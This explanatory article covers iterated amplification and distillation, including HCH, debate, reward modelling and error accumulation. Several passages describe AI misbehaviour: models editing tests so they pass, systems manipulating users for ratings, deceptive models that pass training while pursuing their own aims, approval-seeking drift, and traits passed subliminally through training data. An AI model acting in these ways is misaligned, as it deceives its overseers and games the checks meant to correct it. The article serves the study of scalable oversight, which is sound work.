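# Iterated amplification and distillation: how human-supervised decomposition produces training data and why its cost matters

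## Where a model's training signal comes from

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions that no person can answer or grade alone. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This second step is called distillation, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. Paul Christiano proposed the method in blog posts in the mid-2010s, and in 2018 he and two colleagues at OpenAI published the first experiments with it. Splitting questions and combining answers takes human time, so the 2018 design adds a second model that learns to imitate the person's decisions and then produces the training data in the person's place. People still have to make the decisions that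 this second model learns from, but Christiano and his colleagues expected it to need far fewer of them than the number of examples needed to learn the whole task.

Iterated amplification addresses a shortage of feedback. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs, and this requires a training signal, some indication of which outputs are better. A model cannot learn a task without a signal, and it may learn something else if the signal is wrong. Work in machine-learning theory usually takes the signal as given and deals with how to learn from it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the post that announced the method, addresses where the signal comes from.

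In supervised learning, the signal is a set of examples with the right answers attached. A model that sorts photographs receives thousands of labelled pictures, and training moves its output for each picture towards the label. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a numerical reward for the model's actions, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A game-playing program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but it isn't given the right moves and has to find them by playing.

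Training with a reward model combines supervised learning and reinforcement learning. People compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns from these comparisons, by supervised learning, to predict which output a person would prefer. Its score then serves as the reward for training the original model by reinforcement learning. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback and use it to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, that rating answers is easier, faster and cheaper than writing model answers, and that it shows how one response compares with another. The drawback is that each comparison yields only about one bit of information, however long the rater thought about it.

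### Algorithms, people and tasks beyond both

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can supply the training signal, and gives an example of each case for both supervised and reinforcement learning.

| | An algorithm can supply it | A person can supply it | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
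| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

An algorithmic signal is the easiest to work with. A program can score a game of Go, or check that a list of numbers is sorted, with very little computation and as often as training requires. Much of the recent progress in AI depends on such signals. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, list them among the core drivers of current systems' abilities, and mention numerical answers and machine-checkable proofs in mathematics, and automated tests for code.

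Most useful tasks come with no such check. No formula can determine whether a car has driven well, but a person can drive it as a demonstration, or watch the model drive and judge the result. People's judgments are fallible even on tasks within their reach. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on 3,957 items from eight datasets that resemble real oversight work, such as auditing and monitoring. Committees of three raters, working without AI help, judged 62.5% of the items correctly. The researchers deliberately chose datasets that AI models also found hard, so the figure doesn't estimate human accuracy in general, but it suggests that a human signal can be quite noisy well before a task becomes impossible to judge.

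For other tasks, a person can neither do the work nor tell whether a model has done it well. Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy, research at the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network. The results of some of these tasks eventually become clear, but far too slowly to train on. New data on the long-term health of a city's transit system, for example, arrive about ten years late. Work can also be too long to check, even if it isn't too difficult. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need so long to check one contract that even a single graded example would cost too much.

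Li and colleagues give an example closer to what AI agents now do. An agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science makes many choices that nobody specified. It might compute statistics for hundreds of subpopulations and then build the analysis around the most surprising one. Any trained researcher knows not to do this, but the instructions may not have mentioned it, and an expert who receives the finished work would have trouble judging all of the agent's choices directly.

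### Why an easy substitute fails

When developers can't get the right training signal, they usually reward something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that should benefit society in the long run. Nobody can measure that benefit directly, so the developers train the system on user-reported satisfaction. Among ordinary services, the ones that satisfy users may well be the ones that benefit society, so satisfaction looks like a fair substitute.

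Reinforcement learning, however, searches for anything that raises the rating, including behaviour that was rare or absent when the developers noticed the correlation. The system might keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into giving high scores. Ratings then go up while the benefit to society stays flat or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Harder optimisation makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find behaviour that rates well without serving the goal.

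Something similar already happens with signals that developers thought they could trust. Li and colleagues report that in coding environments with even slight misconfigurations, AI systems often edit the test cases so that they always pass, and leave the problem unsolved. Some of those systems went on to act dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to code. Reward models also tend to give longer answers higher scores. Shah and colleagues suggest that this may be because raters rewarded informative answers, which happen to be long, and the models learned to reward length. Tired or inattentive raters may also use length as a rule of thumb, which would strengthen the effect. Somebody could see what had gone wrong by looking at the edited tests or the padded answers, but it is much less clear that anyone could spot the flaws in a transit plan or a national economic policy.

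A developer could avoid proxies by training the model to imitate human experts. Such a model mostly does things people would do, which removes much of the risk, but its ability stops at roughly the experts' level. To get past that level without a proxy, the developer needs a source of answers better than the experts'.

### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, had such a source. It learned by playing against itself, without copying human games, and improved by using computation to choose each move and learning from the result. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes how this works. The program's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of which player will win. Choosing moves directly from *p* would be fast but comparatively weak,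 so before each move the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. The search uses *p* to decide which continuations to explore and *v* to evaluate the positions they lead to. The move it selects is usually better than the one the network initially favored, because the search has examined consequences that the network could only estimate.

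The network then trains to predict what the search decided, so that next time it immediately proposes a move that previously took 1,600 steps to find. The search now starts from better proposals, so it also gets stronger and gives the network a new target to train on. In principle, this continues until searching no longer changes the network's choice. The general pattern is called expert iteration, a name that comes from work Thomas Anthony and colleagues published in the same year. The search is the expert that the network learns to imitate.

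Two components that learn from each other could agree on bad moves. In Go the rules prevent this, because every game ends with a winner and *v* trains on those results. Even random play produces a winner, so the program gets usable information from its first games. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that having a winner keeps *p* from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments he and his colleagues later ran.

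### The same loop without a winner

Iterated amplification addresses the problem of running a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's when nothing outside the loop determines whether an answer is good. Comparing two transit plans, for example, has no equivalent of the rules that decide who won a game of Go.

Christiano's proposal replaces the tree search with a person who has assistants. At the start the model's answers are useless, so the person answers only questions small enough to handle unaided, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person then takes on slightly harder questions, splits each into parts the model can now answer, and combines the results. The model learns to produce the combined answers in one step, which makes it a better assistant for even harder questions. If all goes well, after many rounds the model can answer questions far beyond any the person could have answered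 or judged alone.

Christiano and colleagues compare expert iteration, their method's closest relative, to dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the answers to its smaller parts. In expert iteration, a neural network replaces the table of stored answers. In Go, the rules of the game define a correct answer, while in iterated amplification the definition is implicit in which subquestions the person asks and how much weight they give each answer. Someone comparing two transit plans, for example, has to decide what kinds of risk are acceptable and how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. The hope is that the model absorbs such value judgments as it learns to answer well.

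OpenAI said that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. "From scratch" slightly overstates this, since people must supply the signal for the small tasks. They must be able to identify the smaller components of a piece of a task, and to do very small instances themselves, such as judging whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. If they can't do both, the method has nothing to build on. If a person combines answers badly, there is no game result to reveal the mistake, so the model learns the bad answer and later rounds may build on it.

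Christiano accepts a less secure basis for training than AlphaGo Zero has because of the problem with proxies. Tree search for a simple real-world goal would optimize that goal as hard as it could, with the results that Goodhart's law predicts. Christiano suggests that starting instead from a model whose aims are already close to the right ones, and letting it think for longer, might make it more capable without changing those aims. Whether the aims survive repeated rounds is one of the main questions about the method.

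### Origin and names

The idea went through several names. Christiano's posts used "capability amplification" for the step that turns a weak model into a stronger combined system, and an early version of the whole scheme was called ALBA. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a summary titled "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which many people shorten to IDA. habryka (2018) shared it on the forum LessWrong on 5 March 2018 in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, recommending it as very understandable and quite compelling.

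*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later the same month, objects that the scheme has too many free variables. An answer to one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and no single concrete set-up appeared to make everything work at once. This description is partly fair, because *Iterated Amplification*, a collection of Christiano's posts, presents the method as a general outline that can be filled in with different algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness.

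In October 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published a specific version of this outline under the name "iterated amplification". In their version, a human expert delegates subquestions to a question-answering model, which learns from the results by supervised learning. They tested it on five toy problems, using a hand-written program in place of the human expert.

Laboratories now treat iterated amplification as one of several methods of scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight), which use AI systems to help people supervise models whose work they could not otherwise judge. Shah and colleagues list it alongside AI-written critiques, recursive reward modelling and debate between two models before a human judge. Google DeepMind focuses mainly on debate. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the document by Shah and colleagues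 as the best statement of their team's overall vision.

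## How a person and copies of a model answer a question together

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model in training X. They write Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. H decides what to ask and what to conclude, and several copies of X answer H's questions. The combined system is slower than X alone, but its answers should be better.

A run starts when H receives a question, Q. H thinks of a subquestion, Q₁, whose answer would help, and a copy of X returns an answer, A₁. After reading A₁, H poses Q₂. This continues for k subquestions, where k is a number the developers fix beforehand, and then H gives a final answer, A. The system stores everything in a transcript:

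(Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

A transcript therefore records k + 1 decisions by H, the k subquestions and the final answer, and the rest comes from X. Each copy works independently and receives only its own subquestion, so H has to phrase each subquestion so that it makes sense without Q. In the 2018 design, H's decisions also train the human predictor, the model that later stands in for H.

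### A worked example with a permutation

One of the paper's five test problems is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation is a rule that sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two numbers going to the same place. Here is an invented one, σ, on the numbers 1 to 8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

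Suppose Q asks for σ¹³(1), the number you reach if you start at 1 and apply the rule thirteen times. H uses a halving recipe. For an even power, H applies half the power twice, and for an odd power H does the same and then applies σ once more. Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1,

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

H asks a copy of X for σ⁶(1) and gets 3. H then asks a copy for σ⁶(3) and gets 8. Finally, H asks for σ(8). The system reads this from the table without using X and returns 5, which H gives as the answer. Going through the table one step at a time confirms it: 1, 4, 7, 2, 8, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 8, 5. H couldn't have written the three questions at the start, because each one after the first contains the previous answer.

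The lookups, which Christiano and colleagues call "primitive questions", are the combined system's only guaranteed source of facts about the table, and they get training started. An untrained X answers at random, so H can't work out σ¹³ with its help. But σ³(1) takes only three lookups, from 1 to 4 to 7 to 2, and X can learn to copy answers like that. Once X can compute cubes, H can get σ⁶ by asking for a cube twice, and once X can compute σ⁶, H can get σ¹³.

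The recipe saves no work by itself. If H broke every subquestion down to lookups, the thirteenth power would split into two sixth powers and a lookup, each sixth power into two third powers, and each third power into three lookups. The total would be thirteen lookups, as many as going through the table directly. H needs only two questions and one lookup because X has already learned the sixth power.

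A mistake by X can lead H to a wrong answer. If the first copy had wrongly answered 7, the second would have correctly reported that σ⁶(7) is 1, the lookup would have given σ(1) = 4, and H would have answered 4 without noticing the error. In some of the other test problems, H can check X's answers. To find the distance between two points in a network, for instance, H asks X for the first stop on the route and then tests whether that stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, H returns a question mark instead of a number.

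### Two transit plans

σ¹³(1) is 5 however H splits the question. In the paper's more realistic example, the choice between two transit plans, the answer depends partly on the split.

H might ask the copies of X which design is more useful, what each would cost in total, and what could go wrong with each. These questions divide further. Someone can estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. They can decide how to weigh costs now against costs later by looking at interest rates, what the money would earn elsewhere, and how much the city prefers to have things sooner. H splits a question only one level at a time, and the smaller questions get their own splits when they come up as training questions.

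Suppose one design is a tram line and the other a network of bus lanes. According to the copies' answers, the tram would carry more passengers, but the buses would cost half as much and reach two outlying districts the tram misses. An H who cares most about total ridership will choose the tram, while one who worries about people without cars may choose the buses. Neither makes a factual error, and X will learn to answer like whichever H trained it, even though nobody wrote down a rule about ridership or outlying districts.

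H's choice of subquestions matters just as much. If H never asks what two years of roadworks would do to the shops along the route, X learns a notion of a "better" plan that ignores them. Christiano and colleagues point out that if developers had an outside measure of a good transit system, they could let an AI search for whatever method best predicted that measure, and wouldn't need a person to break the question down. Without such a measure, H's subquestions define the task, so H's oversights become part of the definition.

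### How much better the team has to be

The person, H, doesn't have to split the question efficiently. If ten copies of the model, X, do only 10% better together than one copy alone, that is a small gain for ten times the work, but X can still learn from answers better than its own. H doesn't need a clever way to combine the subanswers either. H can give them all to one last copy of X and ask the original question again, and that copy should do better than one that never saw them.

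Christiano and colleagues also think copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a team of people. The copies can work one after another, so they can handle tasks that can't be done in parallel, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Human organisations have all these problems and still often outperform individuals, which the researchers take as support for their key assumption.

X doesn't copy the team perfectly, so a team that helps only slightly may not be enough. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen (2020) says that a round is worth running only when amplification adds more ability than distillation takes away. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number could measure ability. If the team does 10% better than the model and copying then loses 4%, the model improves by 5.6% each round and is about twice as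 good after thirteen rounds. If copying loses 10%, the model ends each round 1% worse than it started.

### Questions about material too long to read

Often the hard part of a question is the material that comes with it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks would be in carrying out a hundred-page design document. They call the document the context. Answering well requires understanding all of it, but H may be able to split the question without reading the whole document.

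The person, H, could ask copies of the model, X, what the main parts of the design are, and then what might go wrong in each. H might ask about the signalling system, then its supplier, then the delivery date given in a particular paragraph. H can open and read that paragraph, while X takes in the whole context. In the experiments, X processed the context once and reused the result for every question about it, which made training about ten times faster.

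Another test problem shows how H can work without seeing the context. A function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 possible strings of six binary digits, and Q asks for the total over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where a star can be either digit. Four stars give sixteen matching strings. H only has to fill in the first star with 0 and then with 1, ask for those two totals, and add them. Each of these smaller questions covers eight strings, and repeating the split reduces that to four, then two, then one. A pattern with no stars left matches a single string, whose value can be looked up.

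Sums are unusually well suited to decomposition because the total depends only on the totals of the two halves. A design document, by contrast, might contain a risk that nobody would notice without reading pages 12 and 80 together, so H would have to think of a question that covers both pages.

### HCH

If the model X learned to copy the person H perfectly, H's assistants would all be copies of H. If X then learned to copy that whole team, each assistant would have assistants too. Repeating this without end would produce an infinitely deep tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

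*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines HCH through a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the same idea in terms of training, using Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. Training pushes M to imitate Amp(M), and HCH is the point where the two match, so another round of training would not change M.

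HCH is an attempt to define precisely what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for as long as necessary. Christiano called it the best specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had many problems. In the ideal version, described in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020), time stops for each person while the people below them work, so answers seem to arrive immediately.

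A commenter on Christiano's post asked what a limited version could do, with ten levels of people, each given one day and ten questions to ask. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people doing about three million years of work in total, so nobody can run one to find out. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers, but he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

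If Hugh forwards every question to the machine unchanged, no question is ever broken down, and the definition doesn't fix an answer. Hugh and the machine just repeat each other, so "yes" and "no" fit equally well. Hugh can avoid this by answering what he can himself and splitting everything else into smaller questions, as H does with the powers of σ. The definition could also be satisfied by a "universal answer", a message that brainwashes each person who reads it into giving the same message as their own answer. Christiano agreed that HCH can have more than one solution when the questions don't eventually reach ones a person can answer without asking more, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take deliberate work.

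Zhu (2018) calls the tree described so far "weak HCH" in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. In "strong HCH", the people can also talk to each other directly and keep notes in a shared memory, which helps with tasks that require building up knowledge over time. According to Zhu, Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong version, while most other people still used it for the weak one.

Hubinger notes that reaching HCH exactly would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so a real training run falls well short of it. Christiano therefore defines a version that someone could build. For a given prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Every answer, including those the imagined person relies on, is a prediction made by P, so the system can't be more capable than P.

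The trained model also has no tree of people inside it, and Zhu calls it a common misunderstanding to picture it reasoning like HCH. Something like the tree appears only during amplification, when copies of the model divide up a task. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* uses chess to illustrate the difference. HCH could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but a model that has to answer quickly cannot.

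### The same question in a debate

Amplification is easy to confuse with debate, partly because they have a common origin. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described the shared aim as an overseer who has all of the model's knowledge.

In a debate over the same choice between the tram and the bus lanes, two copies of a model each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. One argues for the tram, and the other argues for bus lanes because they cost half as much. The first replies that trams last far longer than buses. The second responds that the tram budget leaves out a depot, which the judge can check. A human judge then decides which copy made the most true and useful statements. The models train by playing this zero-sum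 game against each other.

In a debate, the judge never has to think of a subquestion, because the debaters look for the weak points. A debate follows one line of argument, while amplification needs an answer to every subquestion. Suppose one debater says that σ¹³(1) is 5 and the other disagrees. The first lays out the three steps σ⁶(1) = 3, σ⁶(3) = 8 and σ(8) = 5. The second must attack one of them, say σ⁶(1). The first defends it by splitting it into two applications of σ³, and the second attacks one of those. Soon they disagree about a single entry in the table, so the judge looks up one number instead of thirteen.

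Debate also takes less work when there are many options. Amplification needs a tree six levels deep to find the best of 64 transit plans by repeatedly splitting the list in half. In a debate, one model names a plan, the other names a better one if it can, and the judge compares the two.

Debate relies on the opponent being good enough to find the flaw. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as something to test in each setting. Christiano and colleagues consider the largest conceptual difference between debate and amplification to be who answers the subquestions. A debater answers them while defending a position on the main question, but in amplification an independent copy of X answers each one and has no side to defend.

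### Models that help with grading

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models help a person evaluate work. The model in training writes the recommendation for the tram or the buses, or even designs the whole system, and the person grades the result. Models from earlier, simpler rounds of training might help by summarising the plan, checking the passenger forecasts or looking for missing costs. The person's grades then train a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

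The person and the assistants have to judge the model's plan, not produce a better one. The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, which is plausible for a novel or a research paper. Leike and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking the bare answer "tram" takes about as much work as making the choice. They propose also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

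These methods overlap. Leike and colleagues classify their own method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation or supervised learning, and Christiano and colleagues expected that many real applications would use Amplify^H(X) to learn a reward. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) separate reward modelling, which they group with methods for agents that act in an environment, from debate and amplification, which they group with methods for systems that answer questions.

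Whether X is trained to copy the team's answers or to earn high grades from the team matters a good deal in practice. A model trained for grades can arrive at a plan that no person would have put together from subanswers, and Leike and colleagues expect this freedom to make their method more competitive on some tasks. It also makes omissions more dangerous. If H forgets to ask about the shops along the route, a model that copies H's answers will ignore the shops, but a model trained for grades may choose a plan that ruins them if that plan is cheaper and none of the assistants checks for the damage.

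## How the slow answers train a fast model, and what is passed on with them

Whether X learns to copy the team's answers or to get good grades from the team, the training signal comes from a slow process. If every question splits into k subquestions, and the splitting continues for d levels until the questions are small enough to answer directly, the tree has kᵈ leaves. With ten subquestions at each node and six levels, a single question requires a million leaf answers, plus 111,111 decisions about how to split questions and combine results. Answering a closely related question the next day means repeating all of this work.

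Distillation removes most of this computation, because X learns to answer questions at each level before H relies on it for the next. By the time a six-level question comes up, X can already answer five-level questions in one step, so H asks ten subquestions and combines the answers. If X needs 100,000 example questions at each of the six levels, and each example takes ten calls, producing them takes six million calls, about as many as answering six questions with the full tree. In the 2018 experiments, learning from an example took roughly as much computation as producing it, which would double the total. After training, each new question takes one call to X.

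### A moving target

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, writes the method as a single line that a program repeats:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Here A is the model, and each pass replaces it with a model trained on the answers of the team it was just part of. The line suggests separate rounds, but Christiano, in a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, said that the iteration should run in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long. The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues worked this way. One process kept producing answers with the amplified system while another trained X on them, so every improvement in X soon improved the answers X was learning from.

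A target that jumps around is hard to learn from, so the version of X in the team used a running average of X's weights over about the last 1,000 training batches rather than the newest weights. Some reinforcement-learning programs similarly compute their targets with an older copy of the network. Early trials suggested that this averaging made training more stable without slowing it much.

X's training questions must also cover all the subquestions H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. If X were trained only on thirteenth powers of a permutation, it would never learn the sixth powers that H needs to compute them. In the toy tasks, the researchers could choose a suitable mix, but for transit planning somebody would have to construct one. The choice of questions would also affect how X divides its limited capacity between topics.

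### Copying answers, copying steps, earning approval

In the 2018 version, X learns by supervised learning to predict the team's final answer from the question. The training set pairs each question with that answer and leaves out the subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues mention imitation learning, in which a model copies an expert's behaviour step by step, as an alternative. X would then learn from whole transcripts, including which subquestion to ask first and what to ask after each reply. The human predictor H' already learns this way. A model that copies the steps has to produce them every time, so it loses some of the speed that distillation is meant to provide, but a person can read the steps and look for mistakes. An AI agent's output is a series of actions, so the steps are most of what a model can copy from it.

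X can also learn by reinforcement, with the amplified system scoring the answers X proposes. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification, and the copying version imitative amplification. With unlimited training, imitation leads to HCH, a tree that contains only people. Approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, each trained to win approval from a person who consults an older model trained in the same way. It's much harder to guarantee anything about this second tree, since its models may give whatever answers win approval. Hubinger notes that approval also leads to HCH if the score measures how close X's answer is to what the person would have said before seeing it.

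As with recursive reward modelling, a model trained for approval may learn faster and become more capable than one that copies, but it may also learn to produce ideas that sound convincing and don't work. Hubinger thinks developers would notice if such ideas failed quickly. If they took years to fail, as a transit plan might, the approval-trained model would look better than it was. Training for approval is therefore harder to defend with a simple safety argument than copying is, but Christiano wrote in another comment on Nguyen's summary that it was his preferred approach to distillation, provided that the overseer is a person together with AI helpers.

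Cotra looks for a middle way in what she calls narrow reinforcement learning, which rewards each action for how reasonable it seems, without waiting for the outcome. One reader worried that a model might create situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat to be seen defeating it. A reply suggested rewarding the change in value from one situation to the next, V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V is a person's judgment of how good a situation is. The model would then lose as much reward by creating the threat as it gained by removing it. But when these rewards are added up over a long run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the value of the last situation minus that of the first, so the model is again pursuing outcomes. The discussion ended with the suggestion that this is acceptable over short periods, though it isn't obvious how short they should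 be for a task such as planning a railway.

### Right answers by another route

Training discards the tree of subquestions, so X can reach the team's answers by a different method. For example, the permutation σ from the earlier example moves all eight numbers around a single loop, so thirteen steps end at the same place as five. A model that learned this could get the answer 5 without computing any sixth powers, even though H never taught it about loops.

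Christiano and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage. Interesting problems can usually be divided into parts, but solving the parts separately may be far less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. A model limited to H's method would have the same inefficiency.

This freedom also means that H's approval of the method doesn't extend to whatever X does instead. Suppose every permutation in training were a single loop of eight. X could learn to subtract eight from large powers, and its answers would match the team's on every training question. But if asked for the thirteenth power of a permutation that contains a loop of three, X would go five steps around that loop instead of thirteen and land in the wrong place, while H's halving recipe would still work. Testing X on more loops of eight wouldn't reveal the difference.

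### How errors accumulate

Copying also introduces ordinary mistakes, and these get into the next set of training answers because X is a helper there. Suppose that H combines answers perfectly, that each harder question needs two correct subanswers, and that X adds a 1% error of its own whenever it learns a new level. If aₙ is X's accuracy on the questions of round n, then

a₁ = 0.99 and aₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × aₙ²

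which gives aₙ = 0.99^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 73% | 0.003% |

A comment on Cotra's summary helps explain the exponent. If the first helper contributes nothing, and each team is one person with two copies of the latest model, then the model after n rounds is in effect imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. In the formula, each person is one chance for a copying error, and a single error makes the result wrong. To stay 90% accurate after ten rounds, X could make a copying error only about once in 10,000 answers.

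Some of the assumptions understate the error. H also makes mistakes, and many questions need more than two subanswers. If a question needs ten correct subanswers, accuracy falls to 33% by the third round. Other assumptions overstate the error. One poor estimate among a dozen may not change which transit plan H recommends, but the formula assumes that any wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. It also treats mistakes as independent. If X tends to get both subquestions right or both wrong, more of the final answers are correct.

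The formula also assumes that X's skill at each level stays fixed. In parallel training, X keeps practising easy questions while it learns hard ones, so its early errors can keep shrinking. With a copying error of 0.1%, accuracy after five rounds is 97% rather than 73%. Christiano and colleagues saw errors accumulate only slightly in their toy tasks, where the amplified system was a little less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below.

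H can also ask three copies each subquestion and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of them are wrong only 0.03% of the time. Accuracy in the example then settles at about 98.9% however many rounds follow, but each question takes six calls instead of two. Nguyen calls this idea reliability amplification, and notes that it would probably slow the growth in ability and works only if the copies don't all fail together. That condition is hard to meet because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. H might do better to reach an answer by different routes, for instance by computing σ⁶ both as two applications of σ³ and as three applications of σ².

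### The argument that safety survives

An inaccurate X is a nuisance. A capable X that works against the people using it would be much worse, and the method is meant to prevent that. The argument is an induction, a form of reasoning that establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. It has three premises:

1. H is trustworthy.
2. If X is trustworthy, H working with copies of X is trustworthy.
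3. If that team is trustworthy, a model trained on its answers is trustworthy.

At the start, X is useless and H works alone, so the first and third premises imply that the first trained model is trustworthy. The second and third premises then imply that the model trained in each later round is trustworthy too.

"Trustworthy" here means corrigible rather than accurate. Christiano told Nguyen that the method is intended to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions, not catastrophic mistakes. He hopes to preserve corrigibility, meaning that a system keeps people informed and in control and lets them correct it. Nguyen reports a further hope that a mostly corrigible model becomes more so over time, which would repair small losses in copying. If so, the third premise needn't hold exactly. But Nguyen also describes how a model might get worse instead. A model that seeks approval might earn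 more of it with slightly sloppy work, because it gets more done, and over many rounds become careless and then unsafe.

The first premise is the easiest to act on, because developers choose who H is and can train and check that person. Objections to the second start from the size of the team. If each of 1,000 helpers has a 0.1% chance of acting badly, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Majority votes help with that kind of lapse, but not with an input that makes every copy fail in the same way. The proposed defence against such inputs is to show each copy so little material that a harmful input can't fit. Nguyen also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A team much more intelligent than its members must get the extra intelligence from how they interact, and that interaction might also make the team untrustworthy even if every member is trustworthy.

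The third premise matters most because the argument uses it in every round. Cotra's version requires that distillation neither introduce any misaligned optimisation nor lose important aspects of what H values. This is difficult to ensure because training compares the student with the teacher on a finite set of questions, and many different models would agree on all of those and disagree elsewhere. The loop-of-eight shortcut is a harmless example. A more serious one is a model that pursues some aim of its own and gives the teacher's answers to get through training. Hubinger calls such a model deceptive. It behaves exactly like an honest model on the training questions, but its later behaviour depends on whether honesty still serves its aim.

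Imitation makes a large departure less likely because it doesn't reward X for inventing anything. A commenter on Cotra's summary considered the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe for roughly this reason. But even perfect imitation on the training questions doesn't determine what X will do on other questions.

### Traits that travel in the data

Recent experiments found a problem that the induction doesn't cover. A student can pick up traits of its teacher that aren't mentioned in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 as subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They tell a teacher model that it loves, say, pandas, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't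 a correctly formatted list of numbers, then train a student on 10,000 of the sequences, starting from the same base model as the teacher. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to name the teacher's.

The size of the effect varies widely. When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But the same base model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. Where the effect does occur, filters have little to detect. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

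There is also good evidence that the number experiments exaggerate the danger. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the transfer in open models depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also faded when the instructions at the top of the conversation changed between training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the instructions used in training and in 13% without them, close to its 9% before training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether LoRA also explains the original results on OpenAI's models.

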